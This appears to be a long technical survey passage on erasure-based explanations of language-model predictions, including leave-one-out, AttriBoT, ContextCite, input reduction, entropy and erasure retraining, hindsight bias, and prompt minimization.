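A trained model may also need retraining for a different replacement value. On SNLI, the version trained with mask tokens preserved the label for 95.9% of pairs when mask tokens replaced the removed words, but for only 44.8% when random tokens did. Training with random tokens worked better, preserving the label for 95.4% of pairs with random tokens and 93.1% with mask tokens. On IMDB, training with random tokens took 21,516 seconds, more than twice as long as training with mask tokens.

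### Removing sentences instead of tokens

A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 800 times as many operations per token as BERT-base, and its prompts are often much longer. In the HotpotQA questions that Liu and colleagues used to test AttriBoT, the supporting text averaged 1,249 tokens. One pass over this text takes about 1.75 seconds at 10^14 operations per second. Greedily eliminating one token at a time would take 780,625 passes, or 16 days.

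Researchers therefore usually remove whole sentences, paragraphs or documents, called sources. The same HotpotQA contexts have about 41 sentences, so leave-one-out needs only 42 passes. Each pass scores the model's original response, since generating a new one would take a separate step for every token.

Larger units make the explanation coarser, since a sentence can contain one essential word and 20 unnecessary ones. Removing a sentence can also change what the remaining text means. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a text that places John in Boston and Charlie in New York, then adds that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John.

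### How AttriBoT speeds up leave-one-out

AttriBoT combines several ways to approximate leave-one-out scores. Liu and colleagues tested them on Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion. The examples below use a context of 40 equally long sentences in ten paragraphs. Exact leave-one-out takes 40 passes over 39 sentences each, so the model processes 1,560 sentences in total.

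Generative language models like these process text from left to right, so a token's internal vectors depend only on that token and earlier ones. If we remove the 30th of 40 sentences, we can reuse the cached vectors for the first 29, and the model has to process only the last ten again. On average this halves the work. Liu and colleagues measured a 1.6-fold speed-up rather than the theoretical twofold one, with no loss of accuracy except small rounding errors.

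A two-stage method scores paragraphs first, by removing one at a time, and then scores the sentences in the highest-scoring paragraphs. In the example, the first stage takes ten passes over 36 sentences. If two paragraphs remain, the second stage takes eight passes over seven sentences. The total is 416 sentence readings, a speed-up of 3.75. For very long contexts, the speed-up approaches the number of sentences per paragraph if the number of paragraphs kept stays the same.

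The first stage can discard an important sentence if its paragraph scores low, for example because another paragraph contains the same fact.

A smaller model from the same family can score the large model's response. Compared with a 70-billion-parameter model, an 8-billion-parameter model needs almost nine times less compute per pass, and a 1-billion-parameter model needs 70 times less. On HotpotQA, the smaller models' scores correlated with the large model's at 0.94 for 8 billion parameters and 0.88 for 1 billion. Models from a different family, such as Mistral 7B, were somewhat less accurate.

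The small model can also prune the sources, keeping only the most promising for the large model to score again. In the example, using an 8-billion-parameter model to keep ten sentences makes the calculation 5.8 times faster. In the experiments, this model's ten highest-ranked sources included 85% of those that the large model scored unusually high. The large model never rescored the other 15%, so it couldn't recover them.

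Combined, these methods were more than 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out and about 30 times faster than generating the response, which implies that exact leave-one-out takes about ten times as long as generation. Answering a HotpotQA question took 18 GPU-seconds, so exact leave-one-out would take about three minutes on one GPU.

At a speed-up of 300, the rankings agreed about 10% less with the sentences that people had marked as important than exact leave-one-out did. The methods agreed less well with the large model's own scores, which matter more for explaining its response. Liu and colleagues also shortened or excluded the longest contexts so that they could compute exact scores, so the methods' accuracy on longer contexts is uncertain.

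Like leave-one-out, all of these methods handle repeated information poorly, and retrieval systems can introduce repetition into a prompt. Liu and colleagues recommend removing duplicates first, but that works only if someone can recognise them.

### Fitting a model to random removals

ContextCite needs fewer passes than there are sources. It removes each source with probability one half, records the probability of the original response, and repeats this with new random choices. It then fits a weighted sum to the results on the logit scale using LASSO, a regression method that sets most of the weights to zero. The remaining weights are the scores.

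For one context of 98 sentences, 32 passes were enough, while leave-one-out would need 99. Fewer passes suffice because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. If k of d sources matter, the number of removals needed in theory grows with k × log d. Doubling the context to 196 sentences, with the same number of relevant ones, therefore increases that number by about 15%, while the number of passes for leave-one-out nearly doubles.

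The passes are independent, and the same passes can be reused to explain every statement in the response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues put their total time at 32 times that of generating the response. This is probably too high, because scoring a finished response takes less time than generating it. According to Liu and colleagues' figures, about 40 scoring passes take around ten times as long as generation.

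The two papers also differ on which method performs better for the compute it uses. Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the top one, three or five sources together and measured how far the response's probability fell. ContextCite with 32 passes matched or outperformed leave-one-out. Liu and colleagues measured how well each method identified the sources with the highest leave-one-out scores, and AttriBoT matched ContextCite with orders of magnitude less compute. The first test is more relevant to finding a small set of sources, because that problem also concerns the effect of removing several sources together.

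Random removal can detect duplicates because both copies are sometimes missing. But if five sentences contain the same fact, only about one in 32 random contexts is missing all five. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their weighted sum to fail when many sources repeat the same information. They suggest setting aside some random removals to check the sum's predictions.

ContextCite predicted the effects of random removals less accurately when Cohen-Wang and colleagues treated words, rather than sentences, as sources, though it still matched or outperformed the other methods. They suggest that a statement depends on a larger number of sources when the sources are words, and that words depend more strongly on one another than sentences do. Both would also make it harder to search for a smallest subset of tokens.

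### Longer contexts and conversations

*Tokengeist* (2026) applies ContextCite to conversations in which a language model acts over several turns. The median conversation in one of its datasets had 77 sentences, but the method used 64 random removals, so the regression had more unknown weights than measurements. Its scores therefore depend on the assumption that only a few sentences matter.

ContextCite took 64 passes over the conversation each time it was used, while methods based on attention weights took one. It may also have to be used several times in a conversation, because the passage behind an answer may itself come from an earlier turn. Tracing sources back through earlier turns raised the share of correct sources ContextCite found from 41.6% to 85.7% on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, but going three steps back took 192 passes.

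Shapley values take even more computation on long contexts. A common approximation adds the sources one by one in a random order, measures the effect of each addition and averages over many orders. For 41 sentences, 100 orders take about 4,100 passes. *TracLLM* (2025) criticises this method because it performs poorly with few orders and takes a great deal of computation with many, especially on long contexts.

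Liaw and colleagues prove that, in principle, the number of model evaluations for leave-one-out doesn't have to grow with the prompt. Their method estimates all the scores together:

1. Give each token a weight from 0 to 1 that gradually removes it from every attention layer.
2. Write the response's log-probability as a power series in these weights. One forward and backward pass gives the linear terms.
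3. Estimate the higher terms by differentiating the gradient further in random directions.
4. Run the model directly for the few tokens with the least reliable estimates.

The number of evaluations grows with √log(1/ε) / ε, where ε sets the allowed error. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method of this kind can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. Their result requires "stability", meaning that the coefficients of the series shrink quickly at higher orders.

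For ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 215 evaluations before we include an unknown constant, so the method is useful only for prompts with more tokens than that. Each evaluation also takes more computation than an ordinary pass because it computes several derivatives.

The evidence from real models is very limited. Liaw and colleagues tested the method on one prompt with 12 short passages and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They computed an exact score for the passage that contained the answer, then kept it in the prompt while they estimated scores for the others. The coefficients shrank over the first four orders, which fits the stability assumption, but only with that passage, the most influential one, held fixed. They call the experiment a proof of concept and note that 12 direct evaluations may be faster.

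### What faster hardware changes

Faster hardware helps polynomial methods much more than exact search. If we ignore attention's extra computation on long texts, leave-one-out takes time proportional to n² and greedy elimination takes time proportional to n³. A processor 1,000 times faster could therefore run leave-one-out on a text about 32 times as long in the same time, and greedy elimination on one ten times as long. Exact search could handle only about ten more tokens, one for each doubling of speed.

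Faster passes have the same limited effect. Even if AttriBoT's 300-fold speed-up applied to every pass of an exact search, the search could cover only about eight more sources in the same time. A HotpotQA context with 41 sentences has 2.2 trillion subsets. At 1.75 seconds per pass, testing them all would take more than 100,000 years, or about 400 years with the speed-up.

Reducing the number of sources helps far more. If a small model selects ten of the 41 sentences and the search deletes the other 31, only 1,024 subsets remain, and the large model can test them all in under four minutes at the speed assumed here. The search then finds the smallest sufficient subset of those ten sentences, if one exists. It can still miss a smaller subset that includes a sentence the small model discarded.

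## Would the exact smallest subset explain the prediction?

With unlimited computing power, exact search would avoid the errors of leave-one-out, greedy elimination and learned masks. Critics of erasure say the exact smallest subset could still be a poor explanation. The remaining words may mean nothing to a reader, the model's output on them may be unreliable, and the search may have removed words that the model used.

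### Remainders that people can't use

In one SQuAD passage, John Jacob Astor IV gave Nikola Tesla $100,000 for a lighting system, but Tesla spent it on his Colorado Springs experiments. The question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" When Feng and colleagues reduced the question to the single word "did", the model gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

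They then tested whether people could use such fragments. For each task, they took 200 examples that the model had answered correctly. One group of crowd workers answered the original versions and another answered the reduced ones. In a separate test, workers saw an original and chose between two shortened versions of equal length, one produced by input reduction and the other by deleting words at random.

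| Task | Human score, original | Human score, reduced | Chose the reduced version over the random one |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 80.6 | 31.7 | 53.7% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4% | 27.7% | 42.3% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4% | 52.7% | 50.6% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2% | 60.6% | 49.9% |
| VQA | 76.1% | 40.6% | 61.6% |

The model still answered all of these reduced examples correctly, because input reduction never changes the prediction. People did badly on most of them and, except on VQA, hardly preferred them to inputs with words deleted at random. On entailment pairs, where the second sentence follows from the first, they did worse than the 33% expected from guessing. They may have chosen "neutral" when a fragment had too little information, which would also explain why their score on neutral pairs barely fell.

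These results show that the fragments are poor explanations for human readers, but they don't show that the fragments misrepresent the model. De Cao and colleagues argue that people can judge whether an explanation seems plausible, but not whether it is faithful to the model. An explanation is most useful when the model behaves unlike a person, and it should then look strange.

"Did" may also have been irrelevant to the answer, because the model always had the whole passage. Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, found that SQuAD questions most often reduced to nothing, in 40% of cases. For these passages, the model has a default answer that it gives without a question. An exact search would return the empty set, which is more informative than an arbitrary leftover word. But the passage can't explain all such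 results, because Feng and colleagues report similar ones for sentiment analysis, where the model reads only one text.

### Overconfidence and entropy training

Feng and colleagues blame the models' overconfidence. Standard training rewards a model for assigning high probability to the correct label of a complete text but never penalises a confident prediction on a meaningless fragment, so the model doesn't learn to become less certain when evidence is missing. Overfitting late in training isn't the whole cause, since versions of the question-answering model saved earlier in training gave similar remainders.

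Their remedy is to fine-tune the model on fragments as well as complete texts. They run input reduction on the training examples, collect the shortest remainders x̃, and maximise:

Σ log f(y|x) + λ Σ H(f(x̃))

The first sum rewards correct predictions on complete inputs. H is the entropy of the model's output on a fragment, which is highest when all labels are equally probable, and λ is the weight on the entropy term.

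This training roughly doubled the length of the SQuAD remainders without reducing accuracy on full questions. The Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?", with confidence 0.52. People's F1 score on the SQuAD remainders rose from 31.7 to 51.6, and people chose these remainders over random deletions 62.8% of the time. They improved much less on SNLI entailment, from 27.7% to 32.4%. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened inputs improved neither accuracy nor the length of the remainders, so the choice of fragments mattered.

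The longer remainders come only from the fine-tuned model. The original model still answers the Tesla question from the word "did" alone, and anyone who has to explain its predictions can't replace it with a model that leaves longer remainders.

Pre-training on large amounts of text didn't solve the problem when Longpre and colleagues tested it, even though other researchers had found that pre-trained models estimate their own uncertainty better. With BERT-base, SQuAD questions shrank from an average of 11.5 tokens to 2.3, and with XLNet-large, another pre-trained transformer, to 2.7. BERT was more confident on the remainder than on the full question in 85% of cases. People gave exactly the right answer to 82% of the full questions, 32% of BERT's remainders, 26% of XLNet's and 17% of randomly shortened questions.

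They also found signs that the remainders aren't just noise. Two models trained from different random starting points produced remainders with an average overlap of 57%, compared with 14% for random fragments. Remainders produced by a model trained on one dataset also helped models trained on another, closing an average of 47% of the gap in F1 between random fragments and full questions.

In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, entropy training reduced F1 by 0.2 points on the dataset used for training and by 2.7 points on average across other datasets, although the effect varied widely. They suggest that the remainders may contain useful signals that people can't interpret. The transfer could also occur because models share a bias, such as favouring the same phrase in a passage when the question is vague.

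### Erased inputs are unlike the training data

A common objection to erasure is that, if confidence falls after a deletion, we can't tell whether the model lost evidence or reacted to an unfamiliar input. Hase and colleagues find this version of the objection unconvincing because, for a given trained model, the cause is clear. Replacing certain words changed the output. A model trained differently might have reacted differently, but that doesn't affect what caused the change in this one.

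They argue instead that the explanation suffers from social misalignment, meaning that it communicates something other than what people expect. People expect a word's importance to reflect what the model learned about that word from data. But the model's output on erased text also depends on things it didn't learn from data, such as its random initial weights.

Their example is a BERT classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. To explain its prediction for "superb", we compare its output for "superb" with its output for the mask token. The mask token never appeared in the classifier's training data, so no example taught it what to predict for that token.

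Suppose two such classifiers both give "superb" a 0.98 probability of being positive, but one happens to give the mask token 0.40 and the other 0.90. The importance of "superb" is 0.58 in the first classifier and 0.08 in the second. The smallest sufficient subset is "superb" in the first and empty in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word. Both subsets correctly describe how the classifiers behave, but the difference between them comes from the mask token, which isn't part of the input being explained.

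Hase and colleagues' solution is to train the model on erased texts too. For every training text, they add a copy that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens and has the same label. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by only 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets. On erased texts, the retrained models were up to 22.9 points more accurate than standard ones.

It also changed the scores of the explanation methods. These are the results for BERT-base on two of the datasets, in percentage points:

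| Dataset and method | Sufficiency, standard | Sufficiency, retrained | Comprehensiveness, standard | Comprehensiveness, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI: Parallel Local Search | −1.7 | 14.2 | 88.0 | 86.2 |
| SNLI: LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| SNLI: Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 | 55.7 | 48.9 |
| BoolQ: Parallel Local Search | −1.2 | −3.5 | 72.8 | 47.8 |
| BoolQ: LIME | 2.2 | −1.6 | 52.0 | 36.3 |
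| BoolQ: random search | −0.6 | −2.5 | 55.8 | 31.6 |

Lower sufficiency scores and higher comprehensiveness scores are better. With standard models, a search on SNLI could find a few words that left the model slightly more confident than the full text did. With retrained models, the best words it found left the model 14 points less confident than the full text did. Hase and colleagues explain that subsets that push confidence close to 0 or 1 are easier to find when inputs with words erased are unlike the training data.

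Retraining reversed some rankings. Anchors had a better sufficiency score than LIME on SNLI before retraining and a worse one after. On BoolQ, random search beat LIME on comprehensiveness only with the standard models. Parallel Local Search stayed ahead in both cases. The comparison is between two sets of models, so some of the change could also come from real differences in how the retrained models use complete texts.

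The two training remedies teach the model different behaviour. Erasure might reduce a hostile review to "terrible", which is good evidence for a negative label. Entropy training would penalise the model for being confident about that fragment. Hase and colleagues' training would reward it for predicting "negative", as long as most reviews that reduce to such a fragment are negative. The smallest sufficient subset could therefore be longer after entropy training than after Hase and colleagues' training, and neither length is the correct one for the original model.

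### The replacement value changes the answer

Some replacement values disturb a model much more than others. Hase and colleagues removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and compared how much accuracy BERT-base and RoBERTa-base lost with each replacement. The mask token and the altered attention mask lowered accuracy least. With BERT on film reviews, the zero vector lowered accuracy by up to 10.5 percentage points more than the mask token did. Using words generated by a language model, as in input marginalisation, was regularly more than ten points worse than the best option.

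This last result is surprising because generated words make the text look more natural, but a plausible replacement may carry evidence of its own. If "dreadful" is erased from "a dreadful film", a language model might well replace it with "great". The new text is a normal input for the classifier but supports the opposite label.

Which words are enough also depends on what replaces the rest. In one negative film review, Bassan and colleagues found that a few words such as "don't" and "off" preserved the label when mask tokens replaced the others. With random words instead, the explanation contained longer phrases such as "really hard" and "off the tv". Random words can push the prediction towards "positive", so the kept words must provide stronger evidence. Across IMDB, explanations were also longer with random words.

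For images of handwritten digits, the order was reversed. The explanations covered 23.7% of the pixels when the other pixels were replaced with zeros and 0.65% when they were replaced with random values. Bassan and colleagues trained a separate network for each type of replacement, so these differences don't come from the replacement alone. Still, neither fixed nor random replacements consistently give smaller explanations.

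Bhalla and colleagues derive conditions under which the smallest mask does find the right features. They divide each input into a signal, the smallest part that contains all the information about the label, and a distractor, which contains none. They prove that the smallest mask equals the signal if three things are true:

- The model's probabilities are the best possible given the data.
- The signal contains no redundancy.
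- No other replacement would give smaller masks on average.

A review with both "superb" and "excellent" can violate the second condition, since either word alone may be enough to decide the prediction. The third condition depends on both the model and the replacement, so Bhalla and colleagues fine-tune the model to be robust to the replacement they chose.

The method was tested on chest X-rays with a faint patch of noise added to every healthy image. The classifier learned to use only the patch, and its accuracy fell from 100% to 0% when the patch was put on the pneumonia images instead. The method's masks scored 0.82 for overlap with the true patch, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best other method scored 0.53. This is good evidence that small masks can expose a known defect, although the signal was a single small patch and the method needs the training data to adapt the model.

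### Why a better search can give a worse explanation

Bassan and colleagues warn that searching for the smallest subset may worsen the problem with unfamiliar inputs. To see why, suppose the label of a 50-token review depends on three words. Any fragment missing one of them should get the other label, but the model is erratic on fragments and gives each one the original label with an independent probability of 1%.

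An exact search tests the 50 single words first and has a 39% chance of finding one that works by accident. If none does, it tests the 1,225 pairs, of which about 12 should work by accident. The chance that no pair does is about 1 in 200,000, so the exact search will almost certainly return one or two irrelevant words.

Once greedy elimination has reached the three important words, it tests only the three pairs among them. There is a 3% chance that one of them succeeds by accident, so the search usually stops at the three words, which are the right answer. The exact search finds a smaller subset, as intended, but that subset is a much worse account of the evidence in the review.

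Real errors on fragments aren't independent, so the numbers are only illustrative. A higher confidence threshold would exclude some accidents, but not "did", which the model answered with 0.91 confidence.

### Hindsight bias and the digit task

Even a model that handles fragments perfectly can use words it didn't need. De Cao and colleagues use the term "hindsight bias" for the error of overlooking this. They demonstrate it with the small network that decides whether one digit occurs more often than another, because they could work out what that network does.

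They generated 10,000 sequences of up to ten digits. Each position had a 50% chance of containing one of the two digits in the question, such as 8 and 1, and otherwise contained another digit. The network has two stages:

1. A feed-forward layer looks at each digit separately, together with the question, and reduces it to two numbers.
2. A recurrent layer reads these pairs of numbers in order, and its final state determines the answer.

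The network was right more than 99% of the time on test sequences. When De Cao and colleagues plotted the pairs of numbers from the first stage, digits that appeared in the question were clearly separate from the others. The first stage therefore filters out irrelevant digits. It processes only one digit at a time and can't count, so the second stage must do the counting.

To decide whether a sequence has more 8s than 1s, the network has to count every 8 and every 1. Yet exact erasure always reduces the sequence to a single digit. For example, it reduces 8, 3, 1, 8 to one 8. Someone who read that as how the network reached its answer would conclude that it ignored the other 8 and the 1.

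De Cao and colleagues measured this error on the outputs of the first stage rather than on the digits themselves. Their ground truth divides the attribution equally among all the outputs that belong to an 8 or a 1. They compared it with each method's scores using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.69 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). In the sequence above, the ground truth gives one third each to the two 8s and the 1, so an explanation that gives all the attribution to one 8 has a divergence of 0.32.

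Exact erasure had an average divergence of 0.27 nats over the test set, the same as integrated gradients. Two methods that add noise to the network's internal states averaged 0.18 and 0.24 nats. Differentiable Masking, the paper's own method, averaged 0.00.

The perfect score partly follows from how Differentiable Masking works. Its mask network keeps or drops each position based on that position alone. After the first stage, it can detect an 8 but not whether the sequence contains another, so it has to treat all 8s alike. It can't drop all the 1s either, because that would turn some "no" answers into "yes". To preserve the answers, it has to keep every 8 and every 1. A mask network with access to all the positions at once could learn to keep a single 8, and would then have the same hindsight bias as exact search.

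Even robust sufficiency can leave out part of the input that the network used. For 8, 1, 8, it requires both 8s but not the 1.

### When the answer explains itself

A similar problem occurs with BERT on the question about where the Broncos practised. Exact search kept little more than "Stanford University" and discarded the question. De Cao and colleagues point out that a model which must select its answer from the text will select those words if nothing else is left. That doesn't mean BERT didn't use the question when it had the full text.

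If the model had wrongly answered "San Jose State", those words alone would probably have been sufficient too, so the smallest sufficient subset may just repeat the answer in this type of task. Longpre and colleagues shortened only the questions because removing parts of the passage can make the answer impossible or trivial to find.

Differentiable Masking kept the words of the question, the verb "practice" and all the places that could have been the answer. It discarded "Santa Clara Marriott", the Broncos' hotel, only once it had the internal states from 13 to 16 of the model's 24 layers. When the model answered incorrectly, the masks still kept the words of the correct answer about 60% of the time. De Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model still treated that answer as a candidate.

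This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the digit task because nobody knows how BERT actually reaches its predictions. The kept words look like the ones a careful reader would use, but De Cao and colleagues warn against judging an explanation by its plausibility.

### What a sufficient subset does establish

A sufficient subset supports a precise, checkable claim about the model's output, and that claim holds even when the words look absurd. But it does not show that the model did not use the other words, or that the kept words were the reason for the prediction.

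Absurd remainders can also be useful. The remainder "did" shows that the model will answer confidently even when the input doesn't form a question, which matters if users type incomplete questions. Leave-one-out would miss this defect if it appeared only after several deletions.

Different models share some of these defects. Feng and colleagues gave 50 reduced SNLI inputs for each label to a second model with a different design, and it made the same prediction as the first 81.3% of the time. Other researchers had already found that a model can often predict SNLI labels without the first sentence, because the people who wrote the second sentences left unintended clues. A short remainder can point to such clues, but more tests are needed to confirm them.

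### Function or process?

The remaining dispute is whether an explanation should describe a model's function, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs, or the process that produces those outputs. An explanation based on erasing words can only describe the function.

A giant table could list the correct answer for every sequence, including sequences with blanks. If the counting network always gives the same output as the table, exact search returns the same subsets for both, even though the network counts digits and the table looks up answers. No faster search, better replacement value or stricter condition can distinguish them, because every erasure test measures only outputs.

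Differentiable Masking uses more than the model's input-output function, because its masks depend on the model's internal states. The masks show what a small network can predict from those states. This is informative about the model's process but is not a direct record of it.

Whether hindsight bias is a defect therefore depends on whether the question is about the model's function or its process. Erasure can show whether a loan application would still have been rejected without one sentence, because that depends only on the function. But it can't rule out that the model used the sentence in the process of reaching the rejection.

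### Shortened prompts for language models

Recent work on prompts confirms that large language models often don't need all their input. In *FrugalPrompt* (2025), most models maintained their performance on four language tasks after a separate pre-trained model chose 20% of the prompt's tokens to remove. *Prompt Minimization* (Juston, Karim and colleagues, 2026) reports that minimal prompts often produce outputs comparable to those from longer ones. However, individual outputs can change even when average performance stays similar.

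Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, required specific outputs to stay the same. Their prompt used worked examples to show a model how to turn programming requests into logical formulas. A shortened version passed if the model produced the original formulas for two test cases, and did so again when they repeated the test.

The search uses delta debugging, a method for shrinking an input that makes a program fail. It splits the examples into segments and tries keeping only one segment or removing one. If neither works, it makes the segments smaller. It stops when it can't remove any single remaining piece, so the result may be longer than the smallest sufficient subset.

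The experiments covered six open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, each at two settings for randomness. The search removed an average of 65% of the examples' 1,749 characters, with a low of 38% for Mistral Small and a high of 87% for Llama 3.3 70B. Larger models usually needed less text, but all the results come from a single prompt.

The shortened prompts didn't always reproduce the original output, even with the randomness setting at zero. Four of the six models matched it in all ten later runs, but Mistral Small produced one of the required formulas in only one of ten. One successful check is therefore weaker evidence for a generated answer than for a classifier that always gives the same output.

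They also depended on the model. At the same setting, the version shortened for Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters produced no valid output in any of the other five models. Of the 30 pairs of different models, 22 produced valid output, with an average accuracy of 78%. A prompt that is sufficient for one model therefore isn't a summary of what the task requires.

Alfageeh and colleagues also infer that models process each example largely on its own, because the search removed 73% of the notes that explained how consecutive examples were related. This inference is open to the objection about hindsight bias. The notes repeat information that a model could work out from the formulas, so it could use the notes when they are present and manage without them when they are absent.

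A better test would keep the full prompt but change the notes to contradict the formulas. If the output changed, the model must have been using the notes, even though it doesn't need them.
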